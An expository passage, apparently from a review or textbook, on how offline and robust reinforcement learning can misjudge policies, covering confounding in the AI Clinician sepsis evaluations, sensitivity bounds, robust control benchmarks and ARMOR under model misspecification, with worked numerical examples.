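So the evaluation depended on about 25 patients with unusually short stays. With one estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other actions 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the average, but patients whose treatment differed from the recommendations count for very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over 24 actions, a single action that differs from the recommended one makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

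The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses for three policies: their learned policy, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated. All three graphs were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and the graphs for vasopressors were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph. Such a graph is therefore almost no evidence that a policy is good.

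The analysis itself may create some of the hidden variables. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, but not the low pressure that prompted the drug. Komorowski and colleagues called the interval "quite coarse" and defended it as a first compromise with the available data. The way patient data are grouped into states also matters. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering from different random starting points with 100 clusters, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

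Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the system is weaker evidence. They used one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their model recommended no treatment for one patient during many hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues correctly replied that this was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one selected patient proves little.

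Their defense of the transition model is less convincing. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But a model can predict the old policy's results perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy. In the hospital example, a model built from the records correctly estimates the value of the doctors' policy at 0.685 but overestimates "treat everyone" by 0.24. The researchers also noted that in more than two thirds of the states, doctors had taken the recommended action over 5% of the time. That helps with scarce data but not with hidden variables. In the example, half of all patients received the treatment that the model overestimated.

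### Errors in the evaluation and harm to patients

The critics showed that the evaluation could not support the claim that the AI Clinician's choices were reliably better than the doctors', but they did not show that its choices were worse. No one measured how much an unrecorded variable had distorted the estimate. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics.

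The disputed estimates came from old records, and the policy had not been used to treat anyone. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had evaluated it only retrospectively and that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Later studies looked at how clinicians respond to its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied whether clinicians would accept recommendations based on the same model, and repeated an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. None of these studies used the policy to direct a patient's care, so they report neither harm nor benefit from it.

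Recent work has not settled whether learned treatment policies help patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had critical care physicians choose treatments with AI advice and scored their choices against expert ratings. These ratings avoid this bias because they don't depend on which past patients survived, although experts can share a mistaken belief. The study still used a policy value estimated from a held-out group to assess the effect of the AI's recommendations on patients.

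The evidence is more direct for systems that only detect sepsis. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, describes a warning system tested across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But the clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain part of the gap.

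Hidden variables have misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts that early observational studies suggested the therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large research program, the observational study showed 40–50% less heart disease among women who took it, but the randomized trial had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was dangerously more common among the women receiving it. Prescriptions fell by 80% after the trial. The two studies likely disagreed partly because women who chose the therapy tended to have healthier habits, which the data did not record.

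### Small biases over many decisions

Hidden variables are more dangerous in sepsis treatment because it involves a series of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that correcting for confounders is already hard with one decision and becomes significantly harder with a sequence. Namkoong and colleagues show why, using an example in which the treatment has no effect.

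In their example, half of the patients will recover and half won't, whatever the doctors do. Suppose the doctors have a faint sense of who will recover, and at each step they treat 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of those who won't. The recovery rate among patients who happen to be treated at every step is then as follows.

| Number of decisions | Recovery among patients always treated | True effect of always treating |
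|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The average stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data was thirteen four-hour steps. The ratio of recovering to non-recovering patients grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and importance sampling attributes the whole difference to the treatment. Even a weak hidden influence can therefore make a useless treatment look nearly perfect.

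### A limit on the hidden influence

If a hidden variable could have influenced the old decisions without limit, the records are of little use for judging a new policy. A sensitivity model assumes a limit on that influence and computes the worst case within it. Kallus and Zhou state the limit in terms of odds, the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. They assume that a hidden variable can multiply or divide the odds seen in the records by at most Γ. Γ = 1 means the hidden variable has no influence, and a larger Γ gives a larger uncertainty set.

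Doctors treat half of the patients, so the odds of treatment in the hospital's records are 1. The true odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for mild cases and 1/9 for severe cases. A limit stated in terms of severity must therefore let the true odds differ from the recorded odds by a factor of at least 9 for the uncertainty set to contain the true model.

Of every 100 treated patients, 84 recovered. The ordinary estimate gives each patient a weight of one. With Γ = 9, each weight can range from 0.56 to 5, but the average must remain one because together the patients represent the whole population. The worst case gives each recovered patient the minimum weight, for a total of about 47, and gives the remaining weight to the 16 who did not recover. The lower bound is therefore 0.47, which is below the doctors' 0.685, so the hospital keeps the doctors' policy.

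| Γ | Share treated, for any value of the hidden variable | Lower bound for "treat everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.60 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 0.47 |

The bound at Γ = 4 equals the true value because Kallus and Zhou define the hidden influence by how each patient would respond to treatment, whereas the calculation above used severity. Doctors treated 70% of the patients who would recover with treatment and 20% of those who wouldn't. The second group's odds of treatment are 1/4, so Γ = 4 is large enough under this definition. Kallus and Zhou's estimator is also more pessimistic because it divides by the total weight instead of fixing the average weight at one. At Γ = 9, it gives 0.37.

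To choose a policy, they use the shared-model comparison from robust baseline regret, with patients' weights in place of transition models. Their theorem is another containment result: if the set contains the true weights, the new policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. More patients do not reduce the width that comes from Γ. The baseline can depend only on recorded variables, so in the hospital example it could be the random half-and-half policy, worth 0.625, but not the doctors' own policy, worth 0.685. The hospital has to compare the new policy with the doctors' policy separately, using the recovery rate it has measured.

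Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone therapy data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the randomized trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit for treatment, whose size they varied, so the results can't be used to decide who should take the therapy. At moderate benefits, standard methods chose policies that did worse than treating no one, while the robust method did better than treating no one for some values of Γ. The robust method also avoided the harm that standard methods caused when the benefit was small, but it did worse than they did when the benefit was large because it treated too few women.

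Namkoong and colleagues handle sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden variable affects only one, at a known step. They argue that this fits sepsis because doctors first see a patient with little recorded history and then follow standard protocols based on measurements. The assumption is reasonable for the first dose of antibiotics but much harder to defend for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout a patient's stay.

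Their Γ also has a different meaning. It compares the odds under two values of the hidden variable, so for severity in the hospital example it would be 9 divided by 1/9, or 81. A simple bound divides every positive return by Γ, which would put "treat everyone" below the doctors' 0.685 at a Γ of only 1.23. Their better bound keeps the average weight at one, and they compute it with a regression that penalizes errors Γ times as heavily when the outcome is below the prediction.

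They compared the two bounds in a sepsis simulator, using two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. They set the hidden confounding to Γ = 5. With the better bound, the policy with antibiotics still ranked higher up to Γ = 5.6, so the comparison gave the right answer at the true level of confounding. With the simple bound, the comparison was already inconclusive at Γ = 1.75. They designed the simulation to satisfy the one-decision assumption, and found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses processes with no fixed end.

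### Justifying the limit

An analyst cannot determine Γ from the records, since many different hidden variables would produce the same data. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing hidden variables with recorded ones. The analyst removes one recorded variable at a time and measures how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone therapy data, most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If no missing variable matters more than these, a limit of about 1.2 is enough. In their calculations, a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to that level with little loss in performance, while one trained with 1.05 could do considerable harm.

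That argument assumes the missing variable is no stronger than the recorded ones, which is doubtful when doctors act mainly on what they see at the bedside. If the hospital recorded only age and sex, removing them might change the odds by 20%, which would not reveal that severity changes them ninefold. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions. A hospital could also have someone read a few hundred charts and grade severity by hand, if the notes mention it.

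Another approach is to find the Γ at which the decision would change, and then ask whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible. In the hospital example, the lower bound for "treat everyone" falls to 0.685 at a Γ of about 2.9. To have that effect, a hidden variable would have to raise the share of treated patients in some group from 50% to about 75%, or lower it to about 25%. The doctors know that they treat far more than 75% of mild cases, so asking them would be enough to reject the switch. If they said they never looked at anything outside the records, the estimate would deserve more trust. A randomized trial gives stronger evidence, because chance decides who is treated and severity can't influence it.

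### Baseline bootstrapping with memory

A variable can also be hidden from everyone, including the doctors. This is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision maker sees only an observation that depends on the true state. Whether the doctors could see the variable matters for safety. If the old policy used only what the log contains, the log includes everything needed to explain its decisions, though the relevant information may have been recorded several steps earlier. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) studies the harder case, in which the old policy uses a hidden part of the state that the new policy cannot use.

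Suppose the hospital's illness now lasts two days, nobody can see its severity, and the chances in the first table apply to each day separately. On the first day, the doctors toss a coin to decide whether to treat each patient. On the second, they repeat that choice if it worked and switch if it failed. An analysis of the second day that ignores the first gives a success rate of 0.647 with treatment and 0.629 without. The true rates for all patients are 0.60 with treatment and 0.65 without, so the analysis wrongly ranks treatment higher. Many patients receive treatment on the second day because it worked on the first, and those patients are more often mild cases.

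Without memory, SPIBB would have plenty of data on both options and would choose treatment, earning 0.60 on the second day, compared with 0.638 for the doctors' rule. With one day of memory, the algorithm distinguishes four situations, according to what the doctors did on the first day and whether it worked. In each situation the doctors always took the same action, so SPIBB has no data on the other and copies them. If they had sometimes departed from their rule, SPIBB could have found an improvement, because after a first day without treatment fails, a second day without treatment succeeds 59% of the time, while a day with treatment succeeds 47% of the time.

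Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, build this kind of memory into the baseline. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states, which it updates after every observation. Combining the observation with the memory turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, to which SPIBB applies. The safety argument holds only if this memory is enough to predict what happens next. If it isn't, the transition frequencies mix patients with different histories, as in the analysis without memory.

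Longer memory makes that assumption more plausible but leaves less data for each situation. The AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 actions. Including just the previous state and action would create up to 14 million situations, but the training data contained only roughly 250,000 four-hour steps. Nearly every situation would have too few observations to meet any sensible threshold, so SPIBB would copy the baseline almost everywhere. No amount of memory would help in the first hospital example, because the doctors saw the severity before making their only decision and no earlier result could reveal it to the algorithm.

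## Neural-network controllers tested on unseen physical conditions

The AI Clinician's model came from hospital records, but engineers usually train a robot controller in a physics simulator. They choose the uncertainty set by hand, as a list or range of masses, lengths and friction values that the real machine might have. Positions and speeds take too many values for a table, so one neural network represents the policy and another estimates its value. Researchers can directly test the policy on a model outside the set by changing the simulator's physical values and measuring the return.

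### Three simulators per task

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, gave their agents an uncertainty set of three simulators for each task. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, the three differed in the length of the pole. The agent acts in only one of them, the nominal simulator. When it learns from a recorded state and action, all three simulators compute what would happen next, and the agent revises its value estimate toward a target. Leaving out a penalty on abrupt policy changes, which all the agents share, the targets are:

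- ordinary: r + γ · (value of the nominal next state)
- soft-robust: r + γ · (average value of the three next states)
- robust: r + γ · (lowest value of the three next states)

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state is worth 80 with the nominal pole and 70 and 30 with the other two. The ordinary target is 80.2, the soft-robust target is 60.4 and the robust target is 30.7. The robust agent therefore learns to avoid actions that would go badly with any of the three poles. The soft-robust agent accepts a bad result with one pole if the other two make up for it, so its value estimate is not a lower bound, even in theory.

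The researchers used nine tasks and tested each agent on three new values. The last column shows how far the most extreme test value lies from the nearest training value.

| Task | Quantity changed | Training values | Test values | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 | 6% |
| Cart-pole balance | pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 10% |
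| Acrobot | first pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 | 19% |
| Cheetah run | torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 | 25% |
| Pendulum swing-up | ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 42% |
| Hopper hop, hopper stand | calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 47% |
| Walker run, walker walk | thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 | 60% |

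The robust agent earned higher returns than the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except the cheetah but never beat the robust one. Each result averages five training runs. Mankowitz and colleagues show the returns only as bar charts, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

The cart-pole results are weak evidence of performance outside the training range, since three of the six test lengths lie between training lengths. The paper's main text also lists the pole lengths in the balance tests as 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 meters, and 2.1 is one of the training lengths. The walker and hopper tests are much more convincing because the agents trained on a narrow range and the robust agent kept its advantage with limbs about 50% longer than those in training.

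### How much depended on the choice of values

Mankowitz and colleagues do not identify a distance at which the robust agent's advantage ends, but on cart-pole balance it disappeared when they changed the nominal simulator. The main experiments always used the smallest value in the set as the nominal one, so the ordinary agent trained only with a half-meter pole before being tested on poles of two meters or more. The robust agent's set also included lengths of 1.9 and 2.1 meters. When the researchers made the middle or longest pole the nominal one, all three agents performed about equally well. On the pendulum, the middle value was still far from the test values, and the robust agent stayed well ahead.

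The largest value in the uncertainty set also affected performance. On the pendulum, raising it from 1.2 toward the test values of 1.5 to 1.7 improved the robust agent's results. On the cart-pole, the robust agents were close to optimal when the largest pole length was near the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 meters. They did worse when it was 3.5 meters, much longer than any pole in the test, but still beat the ordinary agent. The best set was close to the test values, and an engineer can't choose such a set without knowing what conditions the robot will face.

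Extra data does not explain the gains. Mankowitz and colleagues trained the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes, and it did no better and sometimes worse, because it overfitted to the nominal simulator. They also tried domain randomization, which trains an ordinary agent in simulators with varied physical properties and maximizes its average return. Both robust agents did significantly better than the agent trained this way. But the comparison covered only two tasks, and the domain randomization used only three training values, whereas the usual version draws new values from a range in every episode.

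### Why higher returns do not give a floor

These results are evidence that training against a few variations helps a controller cope with others. They do not guarantee a minimum return, even for test values inside the training range.

A pole of 1.2 meters is not in the uncertainty set, although it lies between training lengths of 0.5 and 1.9. Because the simulator is deterministic, this pole leads to a next state that none of the three training poles produces. The floor could still hold under the weaker condition behind the RSVF algorithm, if the new next state is worth at least as much as the worst of the three. That is plausible when performance falls steadily as the pole gets longer, but nobody checked whether the condition holds. Some machines vibrate badly only at an intermediate length or mass, and a set containing only the two extremes would miss that.

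The agent also takes the minimum only at states in its records, all of which come from the nominal simulator. A longer pole may tip into positions that never occurred there, so the value network has to extrapolate their values. The paper proves that the robust update converges if the agent applies it exactly in every state. With a network, the paper's bound on the loss is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in any update. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198 points in tasks where no return can exceed 100.

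### Proxy and contamination sets

Hand-picked sets require an engineer who knows which properties may vary and by how much. Several methods build a set without that knowledge, though the user must still choose its size.

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, consider an agent that learns from a simulator without knowing its transition probabilities. The user specifies a set of possible errors in those probabilities. Since the agent does not know the probabilities, it can't check whether subtracting an error would make one of them negative. The method therefore uses a proxy set, which includes such impossible cases.

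Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.03 and nothing otherwise, and model errors can shift that probability by up to 0.05. The proxy's worst case gives the good state a probability of −0.02, so the expected next value is −2, although no real model could make it negative. This extra pessimism can also prevent the values from converging. If the proxy extends an L1 distance β beyond the real models, each update multiplies the remaining error by up to γ(1 + β), which has to stay below 1. Here β is 0.04, which is acceptable with γ = 0.95 but not with γ = 0.99, where the limit is about 0.01. Shrinking the error set restores convergence but may leave out the true model.

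Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, avoid impossible probabilities with a contamination set. The next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R, and with probability R it can be anything at all. The worst case is then easy to compute, and the learning target becomes

r + γ [ (1 − R) · v(next state) + R · (lowest value of any state) ].

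This needs only one observed next state per update, as ordinary learning does, but the result is very sensitive to R. For example, if a machine earns 1 point per step, γ = 0.99, and the worst state earns nothing forever, the machine's value is 100 points at R = 0, about 50 at R = 0.01 and about 9 at R = 0.1. Setting R to 10% as a modest precaution therefore means planning for a machine that almost certainly breaks down within a few dozen steps.

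The set is also a poor fit for many physical changes. It suits rare, drastic events such as a breakdown, whereas a slightly heavier leg changes every next state a little. In a deterministic simulator, the exact nominal next state would then never occur, but every model in the set assigns it a probability of at least 1 − R. The true model is therefore outside the set for any R below 1, however small the change in weight. The policy may still work with the heavier leg, but not because the set contains the true model.

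### Learned sets

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) defines the uncertainty set over the parameters of the transition model, such as friction, instead of over its probabilities. The agent subtracts a penalty from its value estimate instead of searching the set for the worst case. The penalty grows with the set's size α and with how strongly the parameters affect the value. If the agent has no transition model, the method builds a simple one around each observed next state and treats that state's coordinates as the uncertain parameters.

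In one version, the agent also learns the uncertainty set's shape. It computes how fast the next state's value changes with each parameter and makes the set wider along the parameters with larger effects. The paper's example is a particle moving toward a target, with a separate friction parameter for each direction. When the particle is 4 units away horizontally and 3 vertically, the learned set is an ellipse that allows a change of 0.8 in the horizontal parameter and 0.6 in the vertical one. A circular set of the same nominal size allows a change of 1 in either parameter. The ellipse is smaller than the circle in both parameters, but it allows more change in the horizontal parameter, which matters more here, than in the vertical one.

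Zhang and colleagues warn that an uncertainty set of fixed shape makes the policy too cautious if it is too large and risky if it is too small. Their method learns the shape, but the user still sets the size by choosing α. Their convergence theorem also limits α more tightly as γ approaches 1. The shape depends on the agent's current value estimate. If a parameter has almost no effect near its nominal value but causes a fall after a large change, the agent measures a slope near zero, and the set includes almost no variation in that parameter.

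The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks and a four-legged Unitree A1 robot, and report improved performance under changed conditions. Their main measure in simulation is the average return over a range of physical values. A policy that does well across most of the range can have a good average even if it fails at one end, and a floor is meant to rule out such failures.

### Training against one disturbance and testing on another

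In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared robust methods on five simulated robots, varying three masses or friction values at once. They tested each policy on a grid covering the whole uncertainty set and recorded its worst and average scores. The table shows normalized scores averaged over the five robots, where 0 is the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal robot, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains against an opponent that chooses the masses and friction.

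| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 and domain randomization trained on the same ranges used for testing, so their results show performance inside the set. NR-MDP trained against an opponent that interferes with the robot's actions, but without any changes in mass or friction. It did worse than ordinary training on both measures. RARL, which also trains against a learned opponent, improved the worst case but lowered the average. One likely reason is that RARL's opponent can learn faster than the agent and then disturb it so aggressively that training becomes unstable, as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains.

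Results varied widely between training runs, especially for the worst case, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Plain randomization sometimes matched M2TD3 even on the worst-case score, which M2TD3 is designed to optimize. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), the worst-case score on the cheetah with three varying quantities was 1.09 for randomization and 0.93 for M2TD3, a difference within the margin of error. RARL scored −0.81.

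### The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

Later benchmarks added other kinds of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which a user can corrupt the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. In tests of standard algorithms on the cheetah, random noise in the observations or actions reduced performance most when it appeared only after training. Gu, Shi and colleagues tested specialized robust algorithms with the disturbance present during both training and testing, and one still did much worse when gravity and wind kept changing. Those tests measure how well an agent learns under disturbance. They don't measure how it copes with a disturbance it never met in training, though the benchmark can be used to test that too.

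Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *RobustRLlib*. The main part covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changed conditions in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert or other strong reference. They sorted the conditions into four levels of severity, which for the walking robots meant changing gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Both groups' scores fell from the mildest level to the most severe, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1.

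Most of the policies trained only on the nominal task. Domain randomization in this comparison varied the walking robots' properties by up to 10%, so the three harder levels were outside its training range. The shrinking lead therefore fits the pattern in Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments, where training against small variations helps with larger ones.

Part of the 10.3 points comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. To separate this from the effect of the robust methods' own changes, Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their base algorithms where a matching one was available. "Online" methods learn by acting in a simulator, and "offline" methods learn from a fixed dataset.

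| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |

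Most or all of the gain over the average standard algorithm in the last two rows disappears in the fairer comparison. There is only weak evidence that robust training adds any benefit for a company that has only a fixed log.

Separate tests on a one-legged hopping robot included kinds of disturbance absent from training, and the results were better than NR-MDP's. Domain randomization, which had varied only gravity, body shape and motor strength during training, scored highest when the robot's sensors or motors responded late. ATLA-SA, which trains against false sensor readings, scored highest when the disturbance affected the robot's actions. However, it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard algorithm it builds on, and it uses a memory of the last 100 steps. These advantages may explain its lead as much as the adversarial training does. When several disturbances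 acted together, ATLA-SA and the strongest offline method both fell below half of their normal scores.

A high score can also hide unsafe behavior. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer and tested it in 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as lower friction or longer delays. Domain randomization did as well as SPiDR, a method that adds a safety constraint, with a performance of 99.6%. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did, because its objective did not include the joint limits. A benchmark that reports only the return would miss this difference.

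Robustness to disturbances absent from training has also appeared outside physical control. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language models that call software tools. Training with several kinds of corrupted input reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors by 8.4 percentage points, about 27% of the loss, even though the training included no runtime errors. *AgentRobustBench* attributes this to a general tendency to retry after a failure. The same training did not help the models choose between tools with identical names, where retrying helps little.

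### Wider ranges and real machines

An obvious way to prepare a controller for an unknown environment is to randomize the training conditions over a wider range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares five range widths on 18 tasks with three learning algorithms. The shifted test conditions lie outside the narrow training range, partly outside the moderate one and inside the two widest, so the same test measures extrapolation for some policies and performance within the training range for others. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but the effect depended on the task, the width and the test, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage.

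*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on a wide range of conditions may move cautiously and lose precision even on the nominal robot. It recommends measuring the important properties first and randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that simulated scores can mislead. It compares a policy trained with random variation and noise to one trained without them. In simulation, the policy trained without them survived about as often and was only slightly slower. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. The simulated test of the policy trained without variation and noise could not reveal this weakness because it left them out too.

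According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), researchers working with a four-legged robot in 2018 found that randomizing the simulator's physical properties alone did not make their policy work on the real robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, then randomize over the smaller remaining errors.

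## Model classes that cannot represent the true environment

A planner with records but no simulator has to learn the model from the records. A large problem has too many transitions to estimate each probability separately, so the planner picks a class of candidate models, such as all the settings of one neural network, and uses the data to choose among them. The proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true model is one of the candidates. If it isn't, no uncertainty set drawn from the class can contain the true model, however much data the planner has.

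### ARMOR

*ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison behind robust baseline regret to model classes of this kind. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added a neural-network version and experiments. The user supplies a dataset, a model class and a reference policy π_ref, which serves as the baseline.

1. Score every model in the class by its log-likelihood, which is the sum, over the recorded moves, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each move. Subtract a penalty for errors in the predicted rewards.
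2. Keep every model whose score is within α of the best score. These models form the version space, which serves as the uncertainty set.
3. Choose the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over models M in the version space, of R(π, M) − R(π_ref, M).

Step 3 is the objective that Petrik and colleagues proposed in 2016, without the shortcut of setting some errors to zero. Xie and colleagues call it relative pessimism. The reference policy need not be the one that collected the data, whereas SPIBB's proof requires it to be.

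In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right end. Every recorded move goes left, but the reference policy goes right. Since the data contain nothing about the right side, the version space includes models with a large reward there. Going left does much worse than the reference policy under those models. ARMOR can avoid this only by going right too, so it copies the reference where it has no data.

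### Where the proof needs the true model

The safety proof is the same as for robust baseline regret. The planner can always choose the reference policy, so the worst-case advantage is never negative. If the version space contains the true model, the true advantage is at least as large as the worst-case advantage.

Meeting that condition requires realizability and an α large enough to keep the true model. If the rewards are known and the class contains K models, each wrong model can be compared with the true one by dividing the probability it gives to the recorded next states by the probability the true model gives them. This ratio averages 1 over repeated datasets, so it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Summing these probabilities over the K models shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's score exceeds the true model's by more than log(K/δ). With 1,000 models and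 δ = 0.05, this bound is 9.9, regardless of the number of records.

A larger α is also safe, so the user doesn't have to tune it exactly. But if the reference is already the best policy for some model in the version space, no other policy beats it under that model, and Xie and colleagues point out that relative pessimism then cannot guarantee any improvement.

### When every candidate is wrong

Bhardwaj and colleagues explain in words how to adapt the proof when the class lacks the true model but contains an approximate one, whose log-probability for every possible transition is within ε of the true value. The planner must widen the version space so that it still includes the approximate model, and the guarantee weakens by a misspecification error.

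They don't give a formula for that error, but one follows from the simulation lemma. The approximate model's next-state probabilities are within an L1 distance of about ε of the true ones. The new policy is no worse than the reference under that model, so its true value is at most 2Δ below the reference's, as derived earlier. With ε = 0.02, γ = 0.95 and rewards from 0 to 1, 2Δ is about 7.6, on a value scale of 0 to 20. The number of records does not appear in this term, so collecting more data does not reduce it.

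Widening the version space also matters, because each record can lower the approximate model's score by up to ε relative to the true model's. After n records, the approximate model may score as much as log(K/δ) + nε below the best-fitting candidate, which is about 210 for 10,000 records and ε = 0.02. A planner who kept α at 9.9 might have discarded the approximate model long before the 10,000th record. The differences in score between wrong models generally grow in proportion to n, so a version space of fixed α narrows toward whichever model best fits the logged moves.

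Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that it isn't enough for the approximate model to be close in L1 distance, because its log-likelihood is minus infinity if it assigns zero probability to even one recorded move. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict a sequence one token at a time. In its worst-case example, the losses in one rare context dominate the fit, so even with infinite data, maximum likelihood picks a model whose error is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

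### Two roads in one state

A model can be wrong even when it fits the data perfectly on average. For example, a company sends trucks to a customer by highway or by a mountain road. Trucks arrive on time on 80% of highway trips and 20% of mountain trips. Arriving on time earns 1 point, and the mountain road saves fuel worth 0.1 points. The current policy uses the highway for 95% of trips and earns an average of 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.775 points per trip.

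An analyst models a truck only by its distance from the customer. Trucks on the two roads then share one state, with a single probability q of arriving on time. In the data, q is 0.95 · 0.8 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.77. The values in the table are for α = 9.9 and a data set in which exactly 77% of the recorded trips arrived on time.

| Recorded trips | Values of q in the version space | Promised floor for always using the mountain road | Promised gain over the current policy |
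|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.768 to 0.772 | 0.87 | 0.095 |

With infinite data, the set shrinks to the single value 0.77, and the computed lower bound is 0.87. A company that always uses the mountain road will actually earn 0.30, which is 0.57 below that bound and 0.475 below the baseline.

The promised gain is the same in every row because both roads lead to the same state in the model, so q cancels when the planner compares the two policies. This cancellation is usually an advantage of comparing policies under a shared model, but here it hides the error. Being more pessimistic about q would not help, because the gain is 0.095 for every q from 0 to 1.

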